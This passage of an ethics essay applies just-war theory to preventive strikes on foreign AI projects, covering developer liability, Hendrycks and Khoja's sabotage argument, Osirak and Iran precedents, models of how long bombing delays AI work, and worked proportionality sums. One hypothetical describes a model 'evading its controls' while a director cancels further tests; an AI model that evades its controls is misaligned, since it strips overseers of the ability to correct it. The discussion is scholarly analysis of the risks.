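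But the pedestrian may act only when the car is heading for him. He couldn't have shot the driver in her driveway because cars sometimes go out of control, and a developer with a year of training ahead is like the driver before she sets out. The best reply is that the risks differ enormously in size. A careful trip to the cinema has a tiny chance of killing anyone, whereas a project might have, say, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. McMahan's example of the man considering a murder uses the same figure, but that man is to blame for what he is considering, while conscientious developers are not contemplating anyone's death. Neither example quite settles whether these developers are liable, and a reader who doubts that the driver is liable should doubt even more that they are.

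A negligent developer is easier to hold liable. Suppose engineers warn a laboratory director that a model is evading its controls, and he cancels further tests to meet a launch date. He intends no harm, but he resembles a driver who sets off after a mechanic tells her the brakes are failing. If disabling his machines were the only way to stop him, he would have little ground for complaint, but a technician who never saw the warning would have much more, especially if the attack killed her.

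Liability can also depend on whether the system is actually dangerous, which neither side may know. McMahan distinguishes between what the evidence justifies and what the facts justify. Developers with excellent but misleading evidence of safety would not be to blame for an impending catastrophe, though he thinks they could be liable. If the system was actually harmless, an attacker who reasonably believed otherwise would have killed people who were not liable. In one of his examples, friends of a man who loves horror films hire an actor to pretend to murder him, and the terrified man shoots the actor dead. McMahan finds it hard to believe that someone who poses no threat could lose his right to life just by frightening someone. He allows that people who knowingly make themselves look dangerous may have less to complain about. That could apply to a laboratory's leaders who concealed their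 safety work, but hardly to staff who had no say in the secrecy.

When people are not liable to be killed, an attacker can still appeal to necessity, arguing that killing them prevents a much greater evil. McMahan requires that the people saved substantially outnumber those killed if the killing is intended, and that the attacker discount a speculative danger for its uncertainty. He concludes that only harms "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" could justify a preventive war on this basis. Human extinction clearly would be such a harm, so the fear of losing control of AI fits an appeal to necessity better than an appeal to self-defence against wrongdoers. A government that makes this argument cannot also claim that the engineers it killed deserved to die. It must admit that it wronged them and owes compensation, whatever the outcome.

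### Whether growing power is enough

The fear of dominance raises the old question of whether a state may go to war because another is becoming too strong. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria answered in 1539 that the only just cause was a harm already inflicted. But the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel thought other states could act against a growing power if it had also shown signs of greed and ambition and had refused to give guarantees for the future.

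Vattel had in mind the War of the Spanish Succession, in which Britain and its allies fought from 1701 to stop one royal family from controlling both France and Spain. He later conceded that the allies had been too suspicious. Walzer finds this worrying, because many British soldiers had died by then. He wants evidence of a present intention, because without it a state kills soldiers who may or may not pose a distant danger. A state that attacked a rival's AI project on Vattel's grounds could also be too suspicious, and kill engineers over a model that turned out to be mediocre.

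Superintelligence might increase a state's power far more than a second crown did. If it could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, the rival would be open to attack at any time. Walzer describes Israel in 1967 in almost these words, arguing that accepting Nasser's moves would have done more than shift the balance of power. His reasoning therefore gives some support to a state that is about to lose its only means of deterrence, but none to one that merely expects to become poorer or less influential than its rival. Even in Israel's case, Walzer relies on Nasser's intention to put it in that position as well as on the danger itself.

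From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Few people now think that this gave the Soviet Union a just cause to bomb American weapons plants. The monopoly gave the United States less power than some expect superintelligence to give its owner, because the American arsenal was small at first. But the United States had just used the weapon on two cities, which was far clearer evidence of willingness to use it than a training run is of willingness to use AI.

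### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state's bid for sole control of superintelligence is itself a wrong, which would give its rivals just cause. They argue that such a state could design new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might be able to destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to. In their view, pursuing such power therefore threatens the rivals' survival, so it can count as an act of war, and sabotaging the project is self-defence. They are most concerned about what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. If a rival had a huge fleet of AIs doing this, they write, disruption "would clearly be warranted".

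Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND described the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance. But a woman who points a gun at a burglar acts unilaterally and coerces him, and she may be justified. So the RAND description can be correct without showing that sabotage is wrong, and calling sabotage self-defence doesn't make it any less coercive. The important question is whether a bid for dominance is an unjust threat before anyone has used or threatened to use the resulting power.

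Suppose a neighbour is building a device that could paralyse everyone in the street, and he won't explain why. Your position is worse than in the Paralysis Case because he, rather than an illness, would be making you helpless, but better because you have found no diary. If the police were no help, many people would let you break in and smash the device, but far fewer would let you kill him. Liability is always to a particular kind of harm, so Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is considerably stronger as a defence of disabling machines than of bombing a building with people in it. It is also stronger against a project that aims at sole control than against one whose owners have offered to share the results or open the site to inspectors.

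Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predict that norms will change as officials understand what is at stake. They may be right, but a prediction that people will come to accept sabotage is not evidence that they should, and the officials most likely to change the norm are those who want to use it to justify sabotage. Israel had repeatedly declared that it would treat closure of the Straits of Tiran as a cause for war, but it could also point out that much of the world recognised the straits as an international waterway. By comparison, a state that declares a limit on AI research so far has only its own declaration to cite. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks among several states to settle the limits. If the talks succeeded, crossing a limit would start to look like a breach of something the rival had accepted.

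### When the other side makes the same argument

McMahan asks anyone who defends a preventive war to state in general terms the conditions that permit it, and then to accept what follows when other countries apply them. The Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of making threats. Critics noticed that all of this was also true of the United States. A government can reply that only unjust threats count and that its own are never unjust, but McMahan observes that most citizens of most countries believe this about their own country.

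The table applies several possible rules to the United States and China.

| A state may attack a foreign AI project if… | May the United States strike China? | May China strike the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| it might produce superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| it would give one state sole control of superintelligence | Only if China is set to get there first | Yes, for as long as American companies lead |
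| its developers are likely to lose control of it | If Chinese precautions are inadequate | If American precautions are inadequate |
| its government is preparing an unjust attack with it | With evidence of the plan | With evidence of the plan |
| it breaks a limit its government has agreed to | Only if China signed and cheated | Only if the United States signed and cheated |

The act-of-war argument belongs in the second row, so at present it gives China a better case than it gives the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect Russia to distrust American assurances of peaceful use, and their evidence that companies are planning a recursion comes from the heads of two American firms, OpenAI and Anthropic. They quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and a Chinese official could quote the same sentence to justify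 sabotage in California. The third row extends the argument to allies. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even a state's allies would be justified in grave concern about a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. If that concern amounted to a just cause, Canada, for example, would have one against the United States.

When Global Times responded to the Stokes report in September 2026, it claimed no such right for China and objected to the kind of rule that would create one. It wrote that the global digital order will collapse once a government can label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but Luban and Shue make the same point about general permissions, and the point doesn't depend on who makes it. It also applies to Beijing, so a reader who accepts it should condemn Chinese sabotage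 of an American data centre just as firmly.

Americans who reject the symmetry usually appeal to a difference between the two governments, for example that one answers to voters. According to McMahan, Luban himself doubts that states are equal in a way that requires the same rule for all of them. Such a difference could matter, because a government that abuses its own citizens may be more likely to abuse a decisive advantage over foreigners. But the relevant difference is in how likely each state is to use AI unjustly, and the attacker should expect others to judge its own record by the same standard. McMahan lists several American interventions he considers unjust, including those in Guatemala and Vietnam. A superintelligence could also outlast the government that built it, so the character of today's leaders is a weaker guide to how it will be used than it would be for an ordinary weapon.

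### An attacker with its own project

A government that bombs a rival's project while continuing to build superintelligence itself is acting inconsistently, but it may still have a just cause. A drunk driver is justified in grabbing the wheel from another drunk driver who is about to hit a child. Likewise, if the rival's project really was about to kill everyone, stopping it would be a just cause even if the attacker was equally reckless at home.

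An attacker that continues its own AI project weakens its claim to believe in the danger, unless it thinks its own developers are more careful. In that case, it should be able to describe their extra precautions and offer them to the rival before attacking. If it has no better precautions, the rule it used to justify the strike also applies to its own project.

The problem is worse when the stated danger is that one state will dominate the rest. An attacker that destroys the only competing project and finishes its own merely changes which state dominates. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as an effort to preserve some balance of power, which such a strike would destroy. By their argument, the bombed country would then have a just cause against the attacker.

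The attacker may also have helped to create the threat. McMahan describes a bluffer who makes an unjustified but credible threat, which frightens his victim into moving to attack him. McMahan thinks the bluffer may not then fight back in self-defence, because he is mainly responsible for the situation in which one of them must be harmed. Similarly, if a government announces that it means to dominate the world through AI, and a rival speeds up its own project out of fear, the government can't treat the rival's haste as a new provocation. The government would be less responsible if the rival had been racing anyway.

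Right intention is hard to check, because governments rarely admit to wanting a commercial or military lead. McMahan warns that leaders can use the prevention of future aggression as a pretext for almost any unjust war. A government's other decisions are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. Stokes, for instance, recommends both rehearsing how to stop China from building AGI and preparing to steal the technology if China succeeds. Preparing to steal it makes sense for a country that wants AGI and fears being without it, but would be strange for one that thought the technology itself too dangerous to exist.

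A government with the right intention would want the danger to end, regardless of who gained or lost. It would offer to halt its own project under inspection if the rival did the same, and it would stop attacking once the rival accepted. Refusing to make this offer wouldn't prove that the government was lying about the danger, since it might reasonably doubt that inspectors could detect cheating. But if it refused even when its own intelligence agencies were satisfied with the inspections, the most likely explanation would be that it wanted to win the race.

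## Necessity and the chance of success

Bombing may achieve nothing even if the government ordering it has a just cause and honest motives. Just-war theory therefore also requires that force have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim and that it be necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would be adequate.

The relevant aim is to remove the danger that gave the government its just cause. An attack that only postpones the danger may still have some value, but how much depends on what people do with the extra time.

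To judge whether force is necessary, a government has to compare it with the other available measures. Suppose talks have a 40 per cent chance of ending a danger and bombing has a 45 per cent chance. Bombing's extra deaths then have to be justified by a gain of only five percentage points. People often call this test "last resort", which can mislead, because a government can always make one more offer. It doesn't have to try a measure that is clearly hopeless, but it needs evidence for that judgement.

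A government that meets either the necessity test or the chance-of-success test often has trouble meeting the other. A strike tends to do most damage to a young programme with one site and few experts, but at that stage governments have had little time to try anything else. By the time talks have failed, the programme may be too large to destroy. Both problems appear in past attacks on nuclear programmes, the closest evidence available.

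### Osirak

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's 1981 destruction of the Osirak reactor, which the United Nations Security Council condemned. Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing", as USC Dornsife reports, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak credited it with delaying Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the raid did not substantially delay the program.

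He argues, in part, that the reactor was a poor route to a bomb. Israel's estimate of the reactor's plutonium output implied that Iraq could have made enough for a weapon in roughly a year, but the US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if they had noticed anything suspicious.

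Reiter also thinks the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined. Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

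Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite much waste, Iraq stood on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The word "threshold" is debatable, since Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would not have enough enriched uranium for one bomb until 1993 or 1994.

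The two accounts differ over what Israel was attacking. Reiter says Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. Reiter's source is Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, and he notes that others have accused Hamza of exaggerating or worse. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq had no weapons programme for Israel to delay in 1981, and the raid helped to create one.

Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium into uranium enrichment, where it ran into problems it couldn't solve. Reiter replies that Tamsett puts the reactor's output at about three times Israel's own estimate, and that Iraq had not yet learned to design a working weapon from either material. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's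 Only Nuclear* attributes the lack of a bomb to the war with Iran, which consumed much of the money and industry a bomb would have needed. The absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 therefore doesn't show that the raid worked. The raid also may not have caused all of the programme's growth, because Iraq had been fighting Iran since 1980 and had its own reasons to want a bomb.

Even if the raid did gain ten years, that time ended well for Israel mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors. Nobody could have planned on that in 1981. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox" to Osirak. In this paradox, a military action achieves its immediate aim but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

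Israel can say that it tried other measures first, and the Arms Control Association lists diplomacy, a media campaign, sabotage and assassination. Sabotage and assassination are themselves harmful, and killing a scientist would need to pass the same tests as the bombing. A less harmful measure may also have been available. France had developed a reactor fuel that could not be used as the core of a bomb. François Mitterrand, who favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports, became France's president weeks before the raid, and by December France had decided to supply only that fuel. Some experts think the raid caused that decision, but Reiter finds no solid evidence for it. Israel had little time because the reactor was about to receive its fuel, but it still had a reason to press Mitterrand before bombing.

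### Syria, Stuxnet and Iran

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 is better evidence that a strike can work. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that North Korea was helping to build the reactor, that it had not begun operating, and that Syria bulldozed the ruins afterwards. Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. But the raid was not the only obstacle to another attempt, because Syria had one main site, depended on a foreign supplier, and was in a civil war four years later.

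The Syrian strike is harder to justify as necessary. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but Bush preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel struck without waiting to see whether that would work. Olmert could reply that exposing the reactor would have given Syria time to defend it, and that bombing it once it was running could have spread radioactive material. Those are good reasons to act quickly, but they don't show that diplomacy would have failed.

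Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged perhaps a thousand of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. It killed nobody, as far as is publicly known, so it was much easier to defend on grounds of harm than an air raid. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly estimated that it delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but sceptics noted that Iran replaced the machines and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In 2015 Iran agreed to give up about 98 per cent of that stock, remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection. The United States left the agreement three years later. Stuxnet may have given the negotiators a little more time, but the agreement reduced Iran's programme far more than Stuxnet did.

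Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

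These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Restarting a few centrifuges, rebuilding a destroyed plant and making a usable weapon take different lengths of time, and officials who talk about "setting back the programme" seldom say which they mean. The strikes damaged the part of the programme that outsiders could see, but left them knowing less about the rest. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and after the attack it suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer verify where that material was.

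By March 2026 Iran was at war again, so nobody can find out how quickly it would have rebuilt if left alone, and the forecasts from 2025 can't be fairly tested. The second war also makes it hard to claim that the first had ended the danger.

### What the comparative studies measure

The outcome of a single attack may be due to luck, so researchers have tried to compare many. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that a state was more likely to do so when it had fought the country seeking the bomb before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policies. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear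 of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Another team later reran the original code and data and got the same figure for past conflict, which confirms the calculation but not Fuhrmann and Kreps's explanation of it.

Fuhrmann's own survey of cases complicates the finding about deterrence. American officials left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant that India called off at the last minute. Leaders may plan an attack despite fearing the consequences, but that fear sometimes stops them from ordering it. Fear of an enemy predicts attacks well, which is also worrying because such fear is no evidence of whether an attack would succeed.

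*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), a companion study, examined whether attacks slow a nuclear programme. It covered 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007, separating peacetime raids from wartime ones. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. The wartime attacks were less effective, because aircraft missed or planners didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, for example, Allied bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research, and set back production by a few months.

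Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent. At that stage, international law gives an attacker the least support and necessity is harder to show.

The sample has serious limits. Only two of the attacks were surprise raids in peacetime, and Israel carried out both, against countries that had each put most of their programme in one place. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, give that concentration as one reason those raids had some effect, and doubt that an attack on Iran's more scattered programme would work as well. Leaders tend to attack where they expect to succeed, which makes strikes look more effective than they would be against a target chosen at random. They also tend to attack their most determined enemies, who are most likely to rebuild, which makes strikes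 look less effective. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger.

Some nuclear programmes that were left alone did not end in disaster. South Africa, whose nuclear plant the Soviet Union considered attacking in the 1970s, built a few bombs but later dismantled them. China tested a weapon in 1964, and the catastrophe that some American officials feared did not follow. These cases don't prove that waiting is safe, but a study of what strikes achieve should compare their results with what happened when nobody struck.

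Braut-Hegghammer's International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, offers a hypothesis about which programmes are worth attacking. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that is partway there may give up or try harder. A country that has already mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and many people in its government and industry have an interest in doing so, so an attack may speed up its work. The leading American and Chinese AI projects look most like the last group, with many experienced engineers and huge investments behind them. If the hypothesis holds for AI, an attack is least likely to stop the projects that other governments fear most.

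### How long an attack would delay an AI project

No government is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI project, so any estimate of how long such an attack would delay one has to come from a model. In one model of attacks on American and Chinese computing hardware, even extensive destruction delays superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before a country would have built superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario.

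The calculation starts from a forecast of how much computing power each country will have. It assumes that China's share of the world total, about 14 per cent now, will have fallen to 9 per cent by the time of the attack. More computing power also lets researchers run more experiments and so discover better training methods sooner. The model then removes up to 90 per cent of a country's hardware and calculates how much later that country would reach a given level of AI as a result.

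The attacked country recovers quickly in most scenarios because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's did. Its government can also give nine-tenths of the surviving hardware to the leading developer. If that developer stops serving customers and uses all its hardware for research, a large attack loses most of its effect. After a smaller attack, the developer might have more computing power for research than it would have had in peacetime.

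The estimated delay of one to five years is rough, because it depends on several assumptions and nobody has been able to check it against a real case. The model assumes that the country keeps building at its planned rate. Private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that an enemy had just bombed, and if the government didn't replace their money, the delay would be longer. The model also includes only the loss of hardware, but the deaths of researchers or the disruption of a wider war could lengthen the delay too. The delay could be shorter if the attacker failed to destroy some of its targets. The model assumes it destroys them all, although dozens of sites inside a nuclear power would be far harder to destroy than one reactor in Iraq.

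Some of this resilience comes from differences between AI and uranium. A country that loses its enriched uranium has to produce more. A trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, that its developers can copy and keep in several places. Bombing the computers after training has finished doesn't destroy the model if a copy survives elsewhere. Developers also save copies during training, so an attack halfway through would not necessarily force them to start over.

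AI chips are in many places and have many uses. A government that lost its largest AI site could take over chips used to recommend films or detect bank fraud, whereas a country that loses its centrifuges has no civilian industry from which to take replacements.

Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a country that lost nine-tenths of its chips and never replaced any could do its old work again in just over two years. In practice it would probably take longer, because the loss would slow the country's research into better methods. But bombing wouldn't remove knowledge that thousands of people already have, and discoveries made elsewhere would help the country catch up.

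Attackers would also find it harder to know when to strike. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how aircraft with special filters picked up radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test. AI research leaves no such trace, and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many close followers of the field. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats data centres as easy targets, and the largest are conspicuous, but a government that could find them all might still not know which one was doing the important work, or whether that work had already finished.

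### What a delay is for

Delaying one project may hardly delay superintelligence. Suppose the leading project would finish in 12 months and the runner-up in 18. If an attack set the leader back by two years, the leader would finish in 36 months, but the runner-up would still finish in 18, so superintelligence would arrive only six months later. If the runner-up belonged to the attacker, the attack would also put the attacker ahead.

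For a government that fears loss of control, those six months help only if safety improves in the meantime, as in Bostrom's model. An attack may instead give the remaining developers a reason to hurry before someone attacks them too. The bombed developer would probably rebuild in protected sites under military supervision, where outside safety researchers could see less of its work. A government with this fear should be able to say which safety problem it expects people to solve during the delay, who would solve it, and why they would share the solution with a country that had just been attacked.

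Braut-Hegghammer's brief raises the general question: "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" A government that fears dominance could use the time to protect its nuclear forces or negotiate limits. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the ability to sabotage as a bargaining tool, and *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that states could use it to demand more openness about each other's projects. AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. If such checks worked, even a short delay could lead to lasting limits. But the checks depend on the rival's cooperation, and Iraq and Iran both became harder to inspect after attacks.

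### Less harmful means

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence on AI dangers, keep up with the other's progress, and make its society harder to harm. He considers the last of these the most important, and it includes stronger cybersecurity, protected power and water systems, and disaster recovery plans.

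Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances that reach different fields at different times. If so, no single moment would give one state absolute power. The more likely dangers would be a series of smaller ones, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, and bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent them. He also thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, not on a standing threat to strike first.

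He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. There is also some tension within his plan, because hiding and dispersing AI facilities makes them harder to attack but also makes it harder for the other side to see that nothing alarming is happening inside. And if AI advanced suddenly, a state that had relied on gradual progress might find out too late.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have a similar worry about an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could survive the transition to AGI however it unfolds. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it, but it does address the fear of dominance, because a country that can absorb a rival's breakthrough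 has less need to prevent it. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, much of that ability already exists.

Neither strategy does much about loss of control. A hardened data centre offers no protection against the system running inside it, and a country that keeps pace with its rival is still building the same dangerous technology. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, comes a little closer to addressing the problem. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that very complex systems will sometimes fail however careful their operators are, and argues that countries well prepared for such failures would gain an advantage. That preparation would help after a bad accident, but not after one that caused human extinction.

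Someone who takes that danger seriously needs a measure that slows or limits the work itself, but it need not be force. Offering a mutual halt under inspection would be evidence of right intention, and it is also a less harmful means. It might fail, because a rival could cheat or use the pause to move ahead. But a bombing campaign would not stop a determined rival for long either, so an imperfect agreement should be compared with a temporary delay that begins by killing people.

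Nuclear agreements also have a mixed record. In 1994, American officials were considering an attack on North Korea but instead negotiated the Agreed Framework, which froze the country's plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea worked secretly on enrichment during that time and tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze still lasted longer than most estimates of how long bombing delayed Iran's nuclear program, and it carried much less risk, though critics call the deal a failure.

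### Talks that have barely begun

Officials often call force the last resort when they mean only that they intend to use it next. A refused ultimatum shows very little about whether talks could have worked, especially if the rival had to give up its project before getting anything in return. According to BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, one day after Trump's 60-day deadline for an agreement expired. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet again two days after the attack. Supporters of the attack could argue that Iran was stalling, but Trump had chosen the deadline, and its expiry was not evidence that another meeting would have been useless.

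Talks on AI are at a much earlier stage. In late September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, and their next exchange is due by November. As of early October, the dialogue had produced no limits on AI development and no way to check them, and it may never produce either. But a government can't justify an attack by saying that talks have failed when they have hardly started, and an attack now would probably end them.

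Waiting is risky if the rival is making progress, and a judgement of necessity should account for that. Three more months of talks might allow a project to disperse its hardware or finish its model. But time sometimes brings unexpected solutions. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis of the attacks on Iraq and Syria, lists this among the arguments against striking and gives the example of Libya, where outside pressure ended the nuclear programme without an air raid. A government that still prefers force should be able to show what it offered, whether it would have accepted the same terms itself, and what evidence suggests that the danger will grow faster than the chance of an agreement. It should also consider that a state can usually move from talks to force but will find it much harder to return to talks.

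## Proportionality, civilians and a worked calculation

When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, NATO had a just cause for war, but most people think it would have been terribly wrong to defend the country by force because that might have started a global nuclear war. The philosopher Thomas Hurka uses this example in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* to show that a war can have a just cause and still do too much harm. The same could be true of a government's strike on a nuclear rival's AI project, even if talks had failed and the strike was likely to work.

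### Which gains and harms count

Hurka argues that the test should weigh a strike's harms against only the benefits that belong to the just cause, such as stopping an aggressor, rather than against every benefit. A war might also lift the world out of a recession or speed up the invention of new technology, but those gains couldn't help to justify killing people. By this rule, an attacker may count preventing the catastrophe it expects, but not the market share its own AI companies would gain.

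Hurka also describes aims that can't justify starting a war but do count once a state has another good reason to fight. Disarming an enemy may be one of them. On that view, Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the countries fighting Iraq could legitimately aim to disarm it. Similarly, a state defending itself against an invasion might be able to count the destruction of the invader's AI project as a benefit, though it could not have justified bombing the project in peacetime.

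The harms need more careful assessment than the gains, because it matters who suffers them. An attacker can justify harming people who aren't liable to be harmed only as the lesser evil. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm inflicted, even when the harm inflicted is only a side effect. A strike that would kill 1,000 bystanders and save 1,001 other people fails this test, because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

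McMahan adds that the number of people killed can be excessive even if all of them are liable. He thinks the Falkland Islands belong to Britain, but that killing 100,000 Argentine soldiers to keep the islands would have been disproportionate. So even someone who regards every engineer at a data centre as liable has to consider how many of them would die.

### The sum with every life counted equally

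The figures in this example are invented. A foreign AI project has a 2 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability gives 160 million expected deaths. A strike would remove a quarter of the risk and so prevent 40 million expected deaths.

The strike also adds a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill 500 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. It delays by two years medical benefits that would have saved a million lives a year, which means about 2 million more deaths. The total is about 7 million deaths against 40 million lives saved, so the strike easily passes the proportionality test.

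The strike would still pass if the project were much less dangerous. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the strike saves an expected 0.25 × *p* × 8 billion lives. That equals 7 million when *p* is 0.35 per cent, so on these figures a government could justify bombing a project with a 99.65 per cent chance of not killing everyone.

### Giving inflicted harm more weight

The first calculation gives a death in the war the same weight as a death the attacker fails to prevent. Suppose each war death counts ten times as much, because the attacker's own act put the victim at risk. The 5 million expected war deaths then count as 50 million, which is more than the 40 million lives saved, so the strike fails the proportionality test even before the harm from delay is included. The chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 2.6 per cent for the strike to pass.

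The result reverses at a weight of 7.6 if the other figures stay the same. Nobody can say whether the right weight is above or below that. McMahan puts no number on "substantially greater", and he thinks the required margin varies with the circumstances. It is smaller, for example, when the act protects the person it harms, and when the harm is a side effect rather than a means.

Both considerations favour a lower weight here, because the war deaths would be a side effect and most of the people the war endangers would also be safer from the AI. In the example, the strike lowers everyone's chance of dying in the catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, while the added risk of war raises the average person's chance of dying by only about 0.06 points. But in a city where nine in ten people would die if the war came, that added risk is 0.9 points, which outweighs the 0.5-point reduction and leaves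 the residents worse off.

One could therefore apply the tenfold weight only to people whom the strike endangers on balance, and give everyone else's death a weight of two. If 200 million of the 500 million dead would come from such cities, the expected war deaths count as 26 million. With the cost of delay, the total is 28 million, and the strike passes again. A government could probably find defensible weights for either answer, so it should choose them before it sees the result.

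A multiplier is also a poor way to account for the people inside the building. If the bombs would kill 200 staff, a weight of ten turns their deaths into 2,000, which is negligible in a sum measured in millions. Yet theirs are the only deaths the attacker can be nearly sure of causing. The attacker should consider separately whether the staff are liable and whether it could disable the machines while the building was empty.

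### If the strike makes the race worse

The calculation so far assumes that the strike reduces the danger. If it instead provokes faster, less careful racing that cancels the whole reduction, it saves nobody and still causes 7 million expected deaths. The strike is then disproportionate, whatever weight one gives to inflicted harm.

| Assumption | Expected lives saved | Cost as weighted | Result |
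|---|---|---|---|
| Every death counts equally | 40 million | 7 million | Passes |
| War deaths count ten times | 40 million | 52 million | Fails |
| Tenfold only for people endangered on balance, double for others | 40 million | 28 million | Passes |
| Faster racing cancels the reduction in risk; every death counts equally | 0 | 7 million | Fails |

A planner won't know in advance how the others will react. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the strike removes a quarter of the risk, and a 30 per cent chance that it provokes a careless race which raises the risk by half. On average, the strike reduces the risk by only 2.5 per cent, preventing 4 million expected deaths. That is fewer than the 7 million deaths the strike would cause, even though it would probably make the world safer from AI.

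The only firm number in the example is the 8 billion. The answer depends most on how much a strike changes the total risk, which may also be the hardest input to estimate, because nobody can be confident that a strike would reduce the risk at all. The chance of catastrophe is nearly as hard to estimate. No AI has ever caused one, and informed people give figures from well under 1 per cent to above 90 per cent. Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of war after a strike on a nuclear power, how many people such a war would kill, or how many lives the project would have saved.

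The calculation still has some use. It can show that a case for bombing depends on one assumption, and what someone would have to believe to accept that case. But a minister who reports that a strike "saves 33 million lives" is presenting guesses as a precise figure, and a government can't justify an attack by hoping those guesses are right.

### Would a tiny chance of extinction justify any war?

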